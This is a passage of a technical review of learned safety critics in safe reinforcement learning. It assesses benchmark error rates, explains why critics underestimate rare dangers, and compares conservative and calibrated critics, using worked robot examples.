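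The test compared the critic's verdict on each executed action with the rest of the episode, counting a step as unsafe if any violation followed. In the tasks, simulated robots earn reward for circling or running and incur a cost for leaving a safe region or, in some running tasks, for going too fast. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce | SEDI | Base rate |
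|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 16% |
| AntCircle | 0.221 | 0.312 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 26% |
| DroneRun | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 13% |

Keswani and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive verdict, so what they call a false positive is a missed danger, not a false alarm as in medicine and weather forecasting. Readers who assume the usual meaning will swap the two error rates.

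The critic clearly does better than chance, but it rates between an eighth and a quarter of the steps that precede a violation as safe. Some of these errors may be due to the policy rather than the critic, because the critic, like FAITH's, rates each step as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates reflect both.

FOCAL executes an action marked as unsafe only when the critic has rejected all 16 candidates, so every false alarm is a step where the critic rejected all of them. On AntCircle, this happened in 31% of the steps that turned out to be safe.

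FOCAL's hazard critic is also closer to a probability forecast than most. Its harm measure has only two values, −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. If the critic learns its training equation exactly, its output is −1 + 26P, where P is the discounted probability of a violation when the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The output is positive when P exceeds 1/26, so marking positive outputs as unsafe amounts to a risk threshold of about 4%. Replacing 25 with 99 would lower the threshold to 1%.

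### Whether the benchmarks test rare events

Keswani and colleagues do not report base rates, but the precision they give is enough to calculate them. Precision here means the share of passed steps that turn out to be safe. With precision v and miss rate m,

p / (1 − p) = (1 − F)(1 − v) / (m v)

For AntCircle, v is 0.897, so the right-hand side is 0.688 × 0.103 / (0.221 × 0.897), or 0.36. This gives a base rate of 26%.

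Roughly a quarter of AntCircle's steps precede a violation. All three tasks are well above the 5% cut-off for rare events that Ebert and Milne cite. One reason is that after a single violation, every earlier step in the episode counts as unsafe. The training data also contain many violations. More than 97% of the recorded runs for three tasks with speed limits had at least one.

The scores are still meaningful at these base rates. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested a close relative of SEDI that leaves out the terms with 1 − F and 1 − H, and found that it assessed wind forecasts consistently for both rare and frequent events. But the benchmark results show how well a critic recognises common violations, and we have little reason to expect the same error rates for rare ones.

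Even if the error rates stayed the same, alarms would be much less reliable when violations are rarer. On AntCircle, 47% of flagged steps precede a violation. With the same hit and false-alarm rates but a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct.

The estimates are also less precise than one would expect from thousands of test steps. Keswani and colleagues' standard evaluation uses only 20 episodes for each of three training runs. If ten independent episodes contained a violation and the critic's prediction stayed the same throughout each one, the standard error of AntCircle's miss rate would be about 0.13. For CarCircle, the main results give FOCAL an average cost of 0.00, which is hard to reconcile with 16% of steps preceding a violation, so the two sets of figures may come from different test runs.

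On AntVelocity, where a simulated four-legged robot must stay below a speed limit, no violation occurred in 20,000 steps. The miss rate (zero divided by zero) and SEDI are therefore undefined. The reported precision of 1.000 doesn't show that the critic is good, because a critic that labeled every action safe would also score 1.000. The test does show that the critic raised false alarms on 9.2% of steps.

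At 1,000 steps per episode, 20,000 steps make up only 20 episodes. If none of them contains a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14% per episode, at 95% confidence. Pooling 60 violation-free episodes from three training runs would lower this limit to about 5%. Neither result would show whether the critic can recognise danger, because the episodes contain no violations for it to predict. Measuring a miss rate of around 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04 requires about 100 independent violations. A tester could produce them by pushing the robot or starting it in difficult positions, but the resulting failures would need to resemble those in normal use.

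### A safety critic against a fall predictor

Ju and colleagues compared their safety critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor designed for humanoid robots, on a simulated four-legged robot. SafeFall learns from runs that end in a fall, treating the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last tenth of a second as unsafe. Ju and colleagues' critic instead has a label for every step. They trained on flat ground, then tested both predictors while pushing the robot on flat and uneven ground.

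| Ground | Predictor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce | SEDI | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Safety critic | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.60 s |
| Flat | SafeFall | 0.168 | 0.016 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 s |
| Uneven | Safety critic | 0.176 | 0.061 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.50 s |
| Uneven | SafeFall | 0.248 | 0.013 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.34 s |

Ju and colleagues also use "false positive" for an unsafe episode that the predictor classifies as safe, so the table uses this report's terms. The Peirce and SEDI columns are again calculated from their error rates.

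The safety critic misses fewer falls than SafeFall but raises over four times as many false alarms. Ju and colleagues argue that this is the right trade-off for a safety system, and it may well be. But the comparison doesn't show that the critic is better at telling danger from safety, because the two predictors have almost the same SEDI, and SafeFall's is slightly higher on uneven ground. Lowering SafeFall's alarm threshold might have produced similar error rates. Full ROC curves would settle this by showing each predictor's false-alarm rate at the same miss rate.

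The longer warning time is stronger evidence for the critic, because an alarm is useful only if the robot still has time to react. Part of the difference in warning time comes from the labels, since SafeFall is trained to classify only the last five steps before a fall as unsafe. The reported false-alarm rates may be too low for both predictors. Ju and colleagues calculated them from the last five steps of each episode, so an alarm in the middle of a run that ended safely may not count.

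Ju and colleagues also report accuracies between 0.55 and 0.62, which do not fit the error rates. If a predictor misses 8% of unsafe episodes and raises false alarms in 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy has to be between 92% and 93%. Either the accuracy measures something else or one set of figures is wrong, so the error rates may be unreliable too.

Ju and colleagues trained policies with a safety filter based on each predictor. The policies performed similarly under random noise in the robot's actions, but those trained with the safety critic did better under external pushes, especially on uneven ground. These results are better evidence than the error rates that the critic is useful, but they also depend on how well each predictor suits the filter. The filter corrects actions using the slope of the predictor's output, and SafeFall's output tends to stay high and then drop suddenly just before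 a fall.

### When ranking is enough

Some uses of a critic depend only on the order of its forecasts, and for these critic D is as good as critic C. When Uesato and colleagues searched for rare failures, ranking the starting positions well mattered more than predicting accurate probabilities. EigenSafe's filter also ranks candidate actions, as does FOCAL when it must choose the least hazardous of 16 rejected candidates.

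Ranking is not enough to enforce a fixed probability limit. If an engineer wants to block every action with a risk above 5%, C's forecasts identify the 200 cases to block and D's do not. Lowering D's threshold to 0.02 would block the same cases, but to choose that threshold, the engineer has to test D's calibration, at least near the threshold, by measuring how often violations follow its forecasts.

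A threshold chosen this way can also stop working when the base rate changes. Suppose at most 5% of the actions that pass the filter may precede a violation. The table applies AntCircle's miss rate of 0.221 and false-alarm rate of 0.312 at three base rates.

| Base rate | Share of passed actions that precede a violation | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10% | No |
| 5% | 1.7% | Yes |
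| 0.1% | 0.03% | Yes |

The Peirce score is 0.47 and SEDI is 0.62 in every row. An engineer who has to keep a robot within a risk limit needs to know how dangerous the passed actions are, and no base-rate-independent score gives that information. Ebert and Milne would rightly object to using the middle column to measure a forecaster's skill, because it shows outcomes given the forecasts instead of forecasts given the outcomes.

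## Why learned critics underestimate danger

Like the made-up Critic D, real cost critics tend to underestimate cost. The usual explanation comes from work on reward. In 1993 Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed that an agent seeking high reward comes to expect more than it gets, because it prefers actions whose value it has overestimated. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply the same reasoning to cost, since an agent seeking low cost prefers actions whose danger it has underestimated.

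### The argument from noise

The argument has four steps:

1. A critic's estimates contain errors, some too high and some too low.
2. Learning favours actions with a low estimated cost.
3. The lowest of several noisy estimates is on average below the lowest true cost.
4. The critic learns its estimates for earlier states from these low ones, so they come out too low as well.

In symbols, if Q(s, a) is the true cost of action a and ε_a is an error that averages zero, then

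E[min_a (Q(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min_a Q(s, a)

The estimate for the truly safest action is right on average. The lowest estimate can never be higher than that one, and it is often lower because an error pulls another action's estimate below it.

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 0.05, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages 0.05 − 0.031 = 0.019. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, the true cost is more than twice that average. A tester who checked the critic on random actions would find no bias, because the estimates across all ten actions average 0.05.

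The size of the bias depends on how many actions have similar true costs. If nine of the ten actions had a true cost of 0.15, they would almost never have the lowest estimate, and the expected minimum would stay at about 0.05. For a simple decision problem with k actions, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the corresponding overestimate of reward after n episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bias therefore grows with the number of actions and the noise, and shrinks slowly with more experience.

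### Errors that actions share

A neural network uses the same weights for every action, so its errors for similar actions are usually similar too. This makes the lowest estimate less biased. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the expected lowest estimate when every action has a true cost of 0.05.

| Number of actions | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
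|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The bias disappears only if all the errors are identical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove a similar result for reward without assuming independent errors. Applied to cost, their result means that if m actions have the same true cost and their errors add up to zero with a mean square of C, the lowest estimate is too low by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.02, this minimum is 0.0067. The bias is this small only when nine estimates are slightly too low and one is much too high.

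Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a uniform error in reward estimates should do no harm, because it doesn't change how the actions rank. Cost estimates are different because training compares them with a fixed limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the limit and move the penalty weight λ in the wrong direction.

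### Whether learning needs a minimum

The training equation for a safety critic, like the update that Gao and colleagues use, averages over the policy's next action instead of taking a minimum. Averaging still produces the bias if the policy is more likely to choose actions with low estimates. In the ten-action example, suppose the policy is only twice as likely to choose each of the five actions with the lowest estimates as each of the other five. The average estimate under this policy is 0.045, while the true cost is still 0.05.

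*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves a general version of this bias for reward, which the critic overestimates. The proof compares two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values. The critic rates the first updated policy at least as highly as the second, but the second's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic doesn't underrate the second policy, it can't underrate the first, and it overrates the first if the two rankings differ at all.

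Gao and colleagues get the result for cost by reversing the signs. It holds only if the policy steps are small and the critic doesn't already overestimate the cost of the policy that the true values would have produced, so it doesn't apply to a critic that starts out much too pessimistic. It also gives only the direction of the error. Fujimoto and colleagues say the bias from one update may be tiny, but warn that it can build up over many updates.

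Wu and colleagues point out that in constrained learning, the policy minimises estimated cost only when λ is above zero. When λ is zero, the policy maximises reward alone, so it does not particularly favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. When λ is positive, reward still influences the choice. In the ten-action example, if differences in estimated reward affect the choice as much as errors in cost do, the chosen action has an average cost estimate of 0.028 instead of 0.019.

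The argument applies more directly to hazard critics such as those in FAITH and FOCAL. Their targets depend on the next action with the lowest predicted harm, so the minimum is built into the values they learn.

### How the error spreads to earlier states

In the example of the falling cup, an error in one state's estimate passed to the state before it, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same effect for reward. Fujimoto and colleagues show how the errors add up. If each update leaves the estimate δ below its target, the critic learns

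Q = E[Σ γ^k (c_k − δ_k)]

instead of the sum of the costs c_k alone. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of only 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.01. That hardly matters if the true value is 0.5, but it cancels a true value of 0.01 completely.

Extending the ten-action example back one step shows how quickly the predicted cost can fall almost to zero. Suppose an earlier state also has ten actions, each of which leads to the original state at no cost, and γ is 1. The true cost is still 0.05, but the estimates in the earlier state centre on 0.019, with new errors added. If the critic cannot output negative numbers, the lowest estimate averages about 0.001. This probably exaggerates the effect, because a network's errors are likely to shrink as its outputs approach zero.

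Experience can correct an underestimate, because the agent keeps taking the action until a violation follows. The first violation takes an average of 20 tries if the true risk is 0.05 and 1,000 tries if it is 0.001, so an underestimate of a rare danger can last a long time. An overestimate can last even longer, because the agent avoids the action and collects no evidence about it, but the overestimate also has less influence on other estimates.

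### Measurements of the bias

Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with true costs, which they calculated by averaging the discounted costs of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested two common training methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) keeps each change to the policy small and requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a feedback controller. The estimates were consistently too low during training with both methods and in several environments, although Gao and colleagues show the size of the gap only in graphs.

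Their main experiments use eight simulated tasks. In four, a simple robot or a car drives to a goal or around a circle, and in the other four, robots run under a speed limit. Each method had six training runs per task, each of ten million steps. The cost limit was 25 per episode of at most 1,000 steps. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, an agent at the limit commits a violation about once every 40 steps, so these results are weak evidence about critics for events that happen once in thousands of steps.

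Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a λ penalty to a method that reuses stored experience, severely underestimated cost on two example tasks. They estimated the true cost from 100 episodes. They also tested a version that raises the cost estimate. The raised estimate exceeded the true cost on Hopper, where a one-legged robot's speed counts as a cost at every step, but early in training it did not on PointButton2, a navigation task with sparse costs. They attribute this to the sparse costs, which is plausible, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

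*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) provides the most recent measurements, from five navigation tasks with ten runs per method. Critics underestimated cost early in training, when agents also exceeded the cost limit. Later, the average bias of the paper's own method approached zero, while the other methods' estimates were too high or unstable. These later results are only weak evidence against the argument from noise, because most of the other methods raise their cost estimates on purpose.

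Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that underestimation, not exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse. They base this partly on an experiment in which changing how the agent explored made little difference on the navigation tasks. This suggests that exploration is not the problem, but the experiment didn't directly test how much underestimation matters.

None of these studies establishes that choosing low estimates causes the bias. A simpler explanation is slow learning. The outputs of a new network usually start near zero and costs are never negative, so a critic that learns slowly will be too low at first. (A safety critic with a final layer that squeezes outputs between 0 and 1 typically starts near 0.5, which is too high.)

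The evidence from reward estimates is stronger, because slow learning would make them too low as well. But Fujimoto and colleagues found that they were clearly too high on two simulated locomotion tasks. They compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes.

Gao and colleagues also trained two cost critics and used the higher of their estimates, which should counteract the preference for low ones. The bias shrank but didn't disappear. They attribute the remaining bias to the similarity between the two networks, but slow learning could explain it too.

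These are all measurements of average bias, which is much less informative than a calibration curve. An average error of zero can hide forecasts that are far too low near hazards, as with the warehouse critic whose errors cancelled out. If the average forecast is too low, the cause may be large errors in only a few dangerous states or a small error in every state.

The critic's average error also depends on which states are tested. A trained policy tends to avoid states and actions with high cost estimates, so tests of that policy contain few of the critic's overestimates. An average underestimate in these tests is accurate for the actions the agent takes, but it doesn't show that the critic underestimates danger in general.

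### Why rare violations make the errors worse

The rarer a violation is, the larger the critic's errors tend to be compared with the risk. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.001, and the agent has tried each 1,000 times. The chance that a given action has had no violation yet is 37%, and the chance that at least one of the ten has had none is 99%. A critic that used the observed rates as its estimates would almost always rate at least one action as perfectly safe.

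Training in small batches adds to the problem. If one step in 30,000 is a violation, as in the earlier example of 300-step runs, only about one batch in 470 contains a violation at the batch size of 64 that Gao and colleagues use. In the other batches, the critic's targets are its own estimates for later steps multiplied by γ, which tends to pull its outputs towards zero. A batch with a violation pushes them up again. Unless each batch changes the critic very little, its estimates will be slightly too low most of the time and too high for a short while after each violation.

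Methods that reuse stored experience also train on steps from older policies. These steps are still valid, because the update works out the next action with the current policy. But they come from places the older policies visited, and the current policy may go elsewhere. Wu and colleagues argue that this mismatch increases the errors and therefore the underestimation. In the experiments by Li, Kooij and Spaan, for instance, none of the competing methods taught a simulated humanoid to walk fast enough to reach its speed limit, so its costs stayed near zero. If a later policy ran faster, a critic trained on such data would have almost no examples of speeding to learn from.

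The mismatch is harder to correct when the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that the learned policy can drift towards actions that the data don't contain. The critic estimates the cost of such an action from similar actions, and its estimate may be too high or too low. A policy that searches for low cost will tend to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the agent can't try them out to discover the mistake.

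### Task actions the critic has rarely seen

A critic can also lack the right data when its training examples come from an overly cautious policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) studies a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A hazard critic uses camera images to filter the actions of a separate task policy. In the usual training procedure, all the critic's examples come from a safety policy that is meant only to avoid spills and may never grasp the bag. The critic therefore learns how well the safety policy can avoid a spill, but gets few examples of the lifting and dragging it must later evaluate.

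Nakamura and colleagues tested this by making the arm lift the bag diagonally, which always caused a spill without a filter. The filtered arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials when its critic was trained only on the safety policy's data. A critic trained on equal amounts of data from the safety policy and a task policy led to smoother movements and fewer spills. They plot ten trajectories per method, so 20% probably means two spills.

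Training on more kinds of action may not be the only reason for the improvement. In the mixed data, the same policy chooses both the current action and the next action in each training target. For task examples, the critic therefore learns what happens if the robot continues with the task, rather than if it switches to the safest available action. This forecast is more pessimistic and could prevent some spills by itself. The experiment also measured spills rather than the critic's bias, so it shows that the missing data matter but not that their absence makes the critic too optimistic.

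### Forgetting dangers that the policy avoids

As Ju and colleagues warned, a critic can forget failures once the recent data are almost entirely safe. Suppose a method stores the latest million steps, and the violation rate falls from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 100,000. The stored data then contain about 10 unsafe examples instead of about 1,000. Continuing to train the network on safe steps can change its estimates for dangerous states that it no longer trains on.

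Gao and colleagues cite earlier work by Zachary Lipton and others, who found that agents forget dangerous states and periodically return to them under new policies. Each return produces new violations, the critic relearns the danger from these, and the policy starts to avoid it again. A critic could therefore be accurate when tested shortly after a violation but underestimate the same danger when tested after a long safe period.

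## Whether critics should overestimate danger on purpose

Learning tends to push cost estimates down, so many researchers deliberately raise them. They call a critic conservative if its training makes it overestimate danger. If the real chance of a violation is 0.02, a calibrated critic outputs 0.02, while a conservative one might output 0.06.

A stricter threshold can have the same effect as deliberate overestimation without changing the forecast. Suppose a conservative critic triples every forecast, and a filter blocks actions with forecasts above 0.05. A calibrated critic with a threshold of about 0.017 would block the same actions. The two approaches differ only if the critic raises some forecasts by a larger factor than others, or if something besides the filter uses the forecasts. For instance, a Lagrangian method increases its penalty weight λ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit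 d, so tripled estimates can increase λ even when the real cost is well within the limit.

### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, adapted a method that lowers reward estimates for actions missing from the recorded data. They reversed its sign for cost. Their loss is the usual squared error plus

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions)

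Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy prefers and lowers them for recorded actions. If the critic stored a separate value for each state and action, the loss would be lowest at

Q = target + α(π/b − 1)

where π is how often the policy takes the action in that state and b is its share of the recorded actions there.

Suppose a state has a safe action with a risk of 0.01 and a dangerous one with a risk of 0.09. Both appear equally often in the data, the policy takes the safe one 90% of the time, and α is 0.05. The formula raises the safe action's estimate by 0.04 and lowers the dangerous action's by 0.04, so both become 0.05. The critic now overestimates the policy's average risk almost threefold (0.05 instead of 0.018), as intended, but it underestimates the dangerous action's risk and rates both actions as equally risky.

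This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Recorded actions often come from recent policies similar to the current one, which keeps π/b close to 1. A neural network also cannot set each value separately. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance.

In tests on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar rewards. The most similar earlier method, which used 20 networks to measure uncertainty, also came close to zero failures, but later in training. The earlier methods differed in other ways too, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from overestimation.

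### What the failure bound requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a limit on the failure probability V after each policy update. With high probability,

V ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, and ζ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of runs. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of the policy's actions. δ limits how much one update can change the policy, and ε_C is the largest average change in cost, across all states, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old policy's.

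Overestimation lowers the bound because an agent that follows an inflated estimate has a safety margin. But Δ must outweigh the last term, which is about 1,400 ε_C with the settings in the experiments (γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01). Bharadhwaj and colleagues cannot calculate ε_C in advance, so they use its largest possible value, 2, which means Δ would have to exceed 28. Since they cap the critic's output at 1, Δ cannot exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings.

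The proof also assumes that the agent takes only actions the critic rates below a threshold, which is (1 − γ) times the gap between χ and the last measured failure rate. With χ = 0.03, that threshold is at most 0.0003. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a critic which greatly overestimates danger might never approve an action, leaving the agent waiting forever. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the lowest-rated one if none pass. The researchers accept that this breaks the guarantee early in training, and some failures occurred even with χ = 0.

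### Upper bounds from an ensemble

Wu and colleagues raise the estimate according to how much several critics disagree. They train the critics on the same data from different starting weights and use

Q = mean + k × standard deviation

If five critics output 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.024. The upper bound, which is the mean plus k standard deviations, is 0.099 with k = 2 and 0.062 with k = 0.5, two of the tested values. Critics usually disagree most where data are scarce, so the estimate rises most there. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar idea for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It adds a cost penalty based on the model's uncertainty and adjusts the penalty's size during training.

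An upper bound on cost also rules out some policies that are actually safe. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, based on the squared gap between the estimate and the limit, to keep the policy near the limit and stop it from swinging from one side to the other. The agent then collects more data near the limit, so the critics' estimates converge and the safety margin shrinks. On two example tasks, this made reward and cost much steadier.

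Critics can also give similar estimates because they all lack the same information. If a risky action happens to have caused no violation so far, every network might learn a risk near zero, and adding the tiny standard deviation between their estimates would hardly raise the predicted risk.

### The memory in MICE

Gao and colleagues raise estimates near places where violations have already happened. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost:

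c_I = √(Σ ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

A stored state identical to the new one adds 1 to the sum, a state at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.09, and a state at a distance of 1 adds 0.001. The training program rescales c_I, then adds βc_I to the critic's usual target.

The correction factor β keeps the estimates from rising too far. After update n, it becomes

β_new = γⁿ(β − α(Q − Q*)/c_I)

or zero if this is negative. Here α is the learning rate and Q* is the true cost, which Gao and colleagues estimate from rollouts. If the critic's estimate is too low, β rises, and if it is too high, β falls. In their tests, the bias approached zero while the other methods' estimates stayed too low. MICE is therefore closer to a calibration method than to permanent overestimation.

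Rare violations make this correction unreliable. If the real risk is 0.001, 100 rollouts have a 90% chance of containing no violation, which makes any positive estimate look too high and lowers β. The factor γⁿ also shrinks with each update. If the formula is taken literally, the factor falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates with γ = 0.99, so an underestimate that appears late in training gets almost no correction.

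Gao and colleagues also replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced the policy's performance, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. The agent can't learn from a constant which states to avoid.

### The case for overestimating

Supporters of conservative critics argue that underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate may make a robot fall, while an overestimate may make it take a longer route. Gao and colleagues argue that underestimating cost is also worse than overestimating reward, because it leads directly to actions that break the constraint. Overestimating cost discourages exploration, but they consider that an advantage in dangerous areas.

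An agent tends to discover that its critic has underestimated danger only by committing a violation. This matters most where data are scarce, since the critic's estimates are least reliable there and each correction may require an accident. Wu and colleagues want the agent to prefer actions with both a high reward and a well-known cost.

Supporters also point out that learning already pushes cost estimates down. In the earlier example of ten equally risky actions, the lowest estimate averaged 0.019, although the real risk was 0.05. Adding 0.031 to that estimate makes it accurate on average. This is a good argument for correcting the bias, but not for raising the estimate above 0.05.

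### The case for calibrated estimates

If missing a violation is worse than blocking a safe action, that is a reason to lower the threshold for blocking actions, and the critic's forecast can stay the same. An operator who moves a robot from a warehouse to a hospital can lower the threshold immediately, while a critic trained to overestimate danger may need retraining. Building caution into the critic also makes it easy to apply caution twice. If the critic triples every risk and the operator sets a strict threshold of 0.01, the filter blocks actions with a true risk above about 0.0033.

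Jang and colleagues argue that critics which don't match the real safety probability can make policies needlessly cautious and perform worse, while a well-calibrated critic would allow a precise trade-off between safety and performance. The argument is reasonable, but their evidence for it is limited. Their method, EigenSafe, performed about as well as recent methods in simulation, and it outputs a relative measure of safety, so the experiments don't show what a calibrated probability would add. Poor calibration can also make a policy take too much risk.

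The other objection is that overestimating danger can make it harder for the policy to learn. Many methods adjust actions using the slope of the critic's output, which is how much the predicted cost changes as the action changes. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue that conservative critics flatten this slope by giving high estimates to both dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions. For example, if a critic multiplies risks of 0.2 and 0.6 by five and caps its output at 1, both become 1, and the policy can't learn which action is safer. Adding the same small amount to every estimate wouldn't change the slope, so this objection doesn't apply to every form of overestimation.

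### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues propose a compromise, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which is most conservative where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each recorded step, they calculate an uncertainty u from how strongly the estimate depends on weights that the other steps in the training batch do little to fix. The strength of the conservative term is

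log(1 + u) × 2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average
log(1 + u) otherwise

The conservative term compares the recorded action with random alternatives. Bethell and colleagues write that the loss increases when the alternatives look safer, so minimising it would raise the estimated danger of unfamiliar actions. The printed formula has the opposite sign, so minimising it would lower that estimate. The formula has the same sign in the conference version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues' *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), so readers would have to check the code to know which sign the experiments used.

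USC then tries to reduce the uncertainty. It takes the most uncertain steps in each batch and trains the critic towards a weighted average of the costs at nearby steps where its estimates are more certain. If one neighbour has a cost of 0 and another, three times as far away, has a cost of 0.4, the new target is 0.1. A limit on each change keeps the estimates from jumping. This works well if cost varies smoothly, but it could hide a small hazard surrounded by safe states.

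Bethell and colleagues tested USC on four driving tasks with hazards, a robot arm that reaches for a target, and a simulated runner with a speed limit. The table shows the average cost per episode during training.

| Task | Limit | No safety method | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
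| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

USC's headline figure of about 40% fewer violations comes from CarButton1, where its cost was 6.02, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no safety method. The plain and conservative critics both had lower costs than USC on this task. USC has a clearer advantage in reward, which was higher than the plain critic's on five of the six tasks.

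The other headline figure, an 83% reduction in gradient error, comes from CarGoal2. Bethell and colleagues compared the slopes of each critic's cost map with those of the true map. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC. This supports their claim that conservatism can distort the slope. But the conservative critic's map was still informative, since it separated hazardous from safe areas best, with a contrast error of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for USC.

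The conservative critic also had a higher training cost than the plain one on four tasks, although the difference on CarGoal1 was negligible. Overestimating danger does not reliably produce safer behaviour, perhaps because the policy learns less from a distorted estimate.

After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten times per task. USC reached the goal in every run of the five tasks that have one, but its average cost exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks. On CarButton2, its cost averaged 13.6 against a limit of 5. The plain critic's agent had no cost there because it never completed the task. Costs varied greatly between runs, so ten runs give only a rough comparison.

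### Two places with the same estimated risk

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a ramp or a new corridor, and the estimated risk of falling is 0.01 for both. The robot has fallen 100 times in 10,000 trips on the ramp and has made two trips through the corridor without falling. The corridor has a 98% chance of being harmless and a 2% chance of having a hidden step that tips the robot over half the time.

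For a single trip, the chance of a fall is 1% in both cases. A calibrated forecast should therefore be the same for both, because the corridor's 0.01 already accounts for the hidden step. Conservative methods produce different forecasts for the two cases.

| Method | Ramp | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated estimate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every estimate tripled | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.012 | 0.15 |

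With a threshold of 0.05, only the upper bound in the last row would close the corridor, and a real ensemble's upper bound might not. If each of five networks learned one of the two possibilities, picked according to its probability, all five would miss the hidden step 90% of the time, and their upper bound would then be 0.

MICE would probably raise the cost estimate more for the ramp than for the corridor, because its memory contains falls only on the ramp. USC would be more cautious about the corridor than the ramp, but less so than the visit counts suggest, because it measures uncertainty within one batch. If the data contain a million steps, a batch of 256 includes the ramp about three times and the corridor at most once. For a critic with a separate value for each place, the conservative weights would be about 0.29 for the ramp and 0.69 for the corridor, compared with 0.0001 and 0.41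 if USC measured uncertainty over all the data.

Whether the robot should avoid the corridor depends on what happens after the first trip. Over 100 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 63% on the ramp and about 2% in the corridor. If the operator closes the corridor after the first fall, at most one fall can happen there. Two more safe trips would also lower the corridor's estimated risk from 0.01 to about 0.0025. The corridor is therefore the better choice for an operator who can learn from a fall.

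If 1,000 robots must choose at the same moment, the ramp causes about 10 falls. The corridor usually causes none, but it has a 2% chance of causing about 500. The average is the same, but an operator who couldn't cope with 500 falls has a good reason to avoid the corridor.

In practice, the corridor's estimate of 0.01 would come from a network trained on only two visits to it. If the policy chose the corridor because the estimate was low, the real risk is probably higher on average than the estimate, for the reasons given in the previous section. Raising the estimate would then make it better calibrated.

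### Risk and ignorance in one number

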